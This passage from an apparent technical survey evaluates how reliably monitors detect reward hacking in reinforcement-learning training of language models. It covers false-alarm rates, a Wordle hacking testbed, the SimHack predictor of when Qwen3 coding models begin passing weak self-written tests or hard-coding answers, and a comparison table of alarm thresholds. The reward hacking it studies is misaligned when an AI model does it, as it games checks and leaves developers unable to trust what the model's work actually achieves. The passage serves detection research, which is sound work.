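Measuring such rates takes many runs. If a rule raises no false alarms in 20 healthy runs, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. At that rate and a 5% base rate, about 27% of alarms would be correct even if recall were nearly perfect. Showing that the rate is below 1.5% takes about 200 healthy runs with no false alarms.

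### A stated standard and a fair comparison

The developer has to define harm before counting true and false alarms. The betting test compares the policy with the reference model. To catch a decline from a peak, the developer would instead have to compare the policy with an earlier checkpoint. The definition also needs a tolerance, like ε above.

The healthy runs in the test must have drifted as far as the harmful ones. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* gives an example in which they did. It tested whether records of 2,000 games by a small language model trained to play Wordle could be used to detect that a different policy was hacking. The main statistic was effective sample size, the share of the recorded games that still carry information about the new policy after reweighting them to match its choices.

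| Policy | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- |
| Benign drift | 0.64 |
| Trained on the flawed reward, but not hacking | 0.48 |
| Benign policy that had clearly improved | 0.03 |
| Three hacking policies | 0.00 each |

The statistic seemed to separate hacking from healthy training perfectly when the benign-drift policy was the only comparison, but the improved policy also fell below the reliability threshold of 0.05. When hacking was compared with a benign control matched on the variance of the weights, none of six diagnostics passed the test for being specific to hacking. The share of moves that the recorded policy would almost never have chosen did separate the benign policies from the rest. It was at most 0.05 for benign policies, 0.12 for a bad policy that wasn't hacking, and 0.15 to 0.16 for the hackers. The author doesn't treat this share as a detector, because the experiment included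 no benign policy with very different preferences. The results come from one small model and a single random seed.

### Fixing the threshold before the test

A threshold can look excellent if the developer chooses it on the same runs used to judge it. Suppose a developer has three harmful runs and three healthy ones, and tries 20 independent statistics that are all useless. Each statistic has a 10% chance of perfectly separating the harmful runs from the healthy ones, so there is an 88% chance that at least one will. A threshold set in the gap would then have perfect recall and no false alarms on those six runs.

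The Wordle study includes an example of such luck. The author certified one policy as a hacker because its true score was 0.051 lower than the starting model's, but withdrew the certification after two more runs of the same recipe, measured with a less noisy comparison, gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002. A rule tuned to catch the first policy would have been fitted to noise.

The evidence for a threshold should come from different runs than those used to choose the statistic, the threshold and the length of the monitoring period. A small p-value doesn't remove the need for separate runs. For example, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) reports differences in detection performance with p below 0.01. This makes chance an unlikely explanation for the differences, but it doesn't give the false alarm rate in a different kind of training run.

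### SimHack as a test of transfer

The second set of runs should also use reward models and algorithms that were not used to set the threshold. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports one of the more demanding tests of transfer, although it predicts when hacking will take over instead of detecting it during a run.

Qwen3 models were trained to solve programming problems. A model earned full reward if its code passed either the real tests or weaker tests that it could write itself. For each problem, the SimHack simulator tracks the probability that the model's next attempt will be correct, hack the tests or do neither. At every simulated step, it draws attempts from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities for all problems using patterns learned from real runs.

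Deng, Bie and Ponomareva fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all using the same training recipe. They then predicted hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes, which varied the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. They checked the predictions against ten real runs of each recipe.

| Prediction from | Error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
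| --- | --- | --- |
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Five real runs did worse because hacking began at very different times, even with the same training recipe. A developer who set a stopping step from a few earlier runs would face the same uncertainty.

The training recipe also affected the timing of the onset more than the model's initial behaviour did. A model that hacked more often before training didn't necessarily reach the onset sooner. Allowing more attempts per problem and ordering problems from easy to hard both tended to make it earlier. With four better orders picked using the simulator, the onset in real training came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders.

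SimHack defines onset as the first step where at least half of attempts are hacks. This is late for an alarm, since 30% hacking could already be unacceptable. Reaching onset also doesn't establish harm. If correct answers rose from 20% to 45% of attempts while hacks rose from zero to 50%, the run would have reached onset even though the model solved more problems than before.

Runs that never reach 50% are treated as having their onset at the last step. Both prediction methods had zero error on one of the eight recipes, probably because none of its runs reached 50%. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%, which is still good.

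The predictions transferred across model sizes and training settings, but the problems and the loophole stayed the same. The researchers refitted the simulator for a second loophole, in which the model hard-coded the answers to visible examples. Every run used the same type of reinforcement learning algorithm and took its reward from code tests rather than a learned reward model. The results therefore give no evidence about a new reward model. They show that large tests are practical with small models, since the dataset of 325 runs took about 9,000 GPU hours.

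### How the rules compare

The table compares the requirements with the rules that have a stated alarm level or limit. It omits disagreement among reward models, similarity of hidden states, and update direction because the researchers who studied them didn't set an alarm level.

| Rule | Standard of harm | Healthy runs with equal drift | Source of the threshold | Evidence on new reward models or algorithms | Cost of errors |
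| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population Stability Index above 0.25 | None; responds to any change | None | An example in a 1994 credit-scoring text | None | None given |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at 5% | None; responds to any change | None | Statistical convention | None | None given |
| rlwatch drift counter | None; can't tell hacking from learning | None | Default settings with no stated source | None | Low, since the warning only prompts a check |
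| rlwatch variance limit | None; responds to a wider spread | None | Three times the variance of the first 20 steps after warm-up | One synthetic run and one GPT-2 run | Warning at three times the baseline, critical alert at six |
| SAHOO drift index above 0.44 | Human labels of large drift, not of harm | None | Fitted to labelled tasks | New kinds of task need new calibration | Only the balance built into the F1 score |
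| Limit on KL divergence | Gold reward past its peak | Can't separate runs at the same distance | Peak of a fitted curve | The peak moves with both | None given |
| InfoRM outliers (Miao and colleagues) | GPT-4's labels of hacked answers | None; healthy runs stayed closer | 1% cut-off for single answers | Four base models, but always InfoRM's own latent space | None given |
| Evaluator Stress Tests | Experts' labels of hacking | None reported | No separate results for this method | The 15 environments tested six other detectors | None given |
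| Bait, planted answers at or above the policy's average | Planted answers known to be harmful | Doesn't apply; tests the reward function | Zero, from the way training raises above-average answers | Simulated training on three tasks | Accuracy on ordinary tasks hardly changed |
| EvalStop, two falls in a row | Falling evaluation score | Simulated healthy runs, without matched drift | Compared with one to five falls in the same simulator | No real training runs | Computing time, but not lost quality |
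| Preference controller, drift above 0.2 | None; win rate measured afterwards | None | Best of four values tried | None for the threshold | Win rates for thresholds that were too low or too high |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | A chosen risk rises past a tolerance | Not needed for the false alarm limit | The user's limit on false alarms | The limit doesn't depend on either; tests covered models in use, not RLHF | The user can set the limit to suit them |
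| Betting test on human comparisons | People prefer the reference model more than half the time | Not needed for the false alarm limit | 20, for a 5% limit | The limit doesn't depend on either; no trial on real runs | The user can set the alarm level to suit them |
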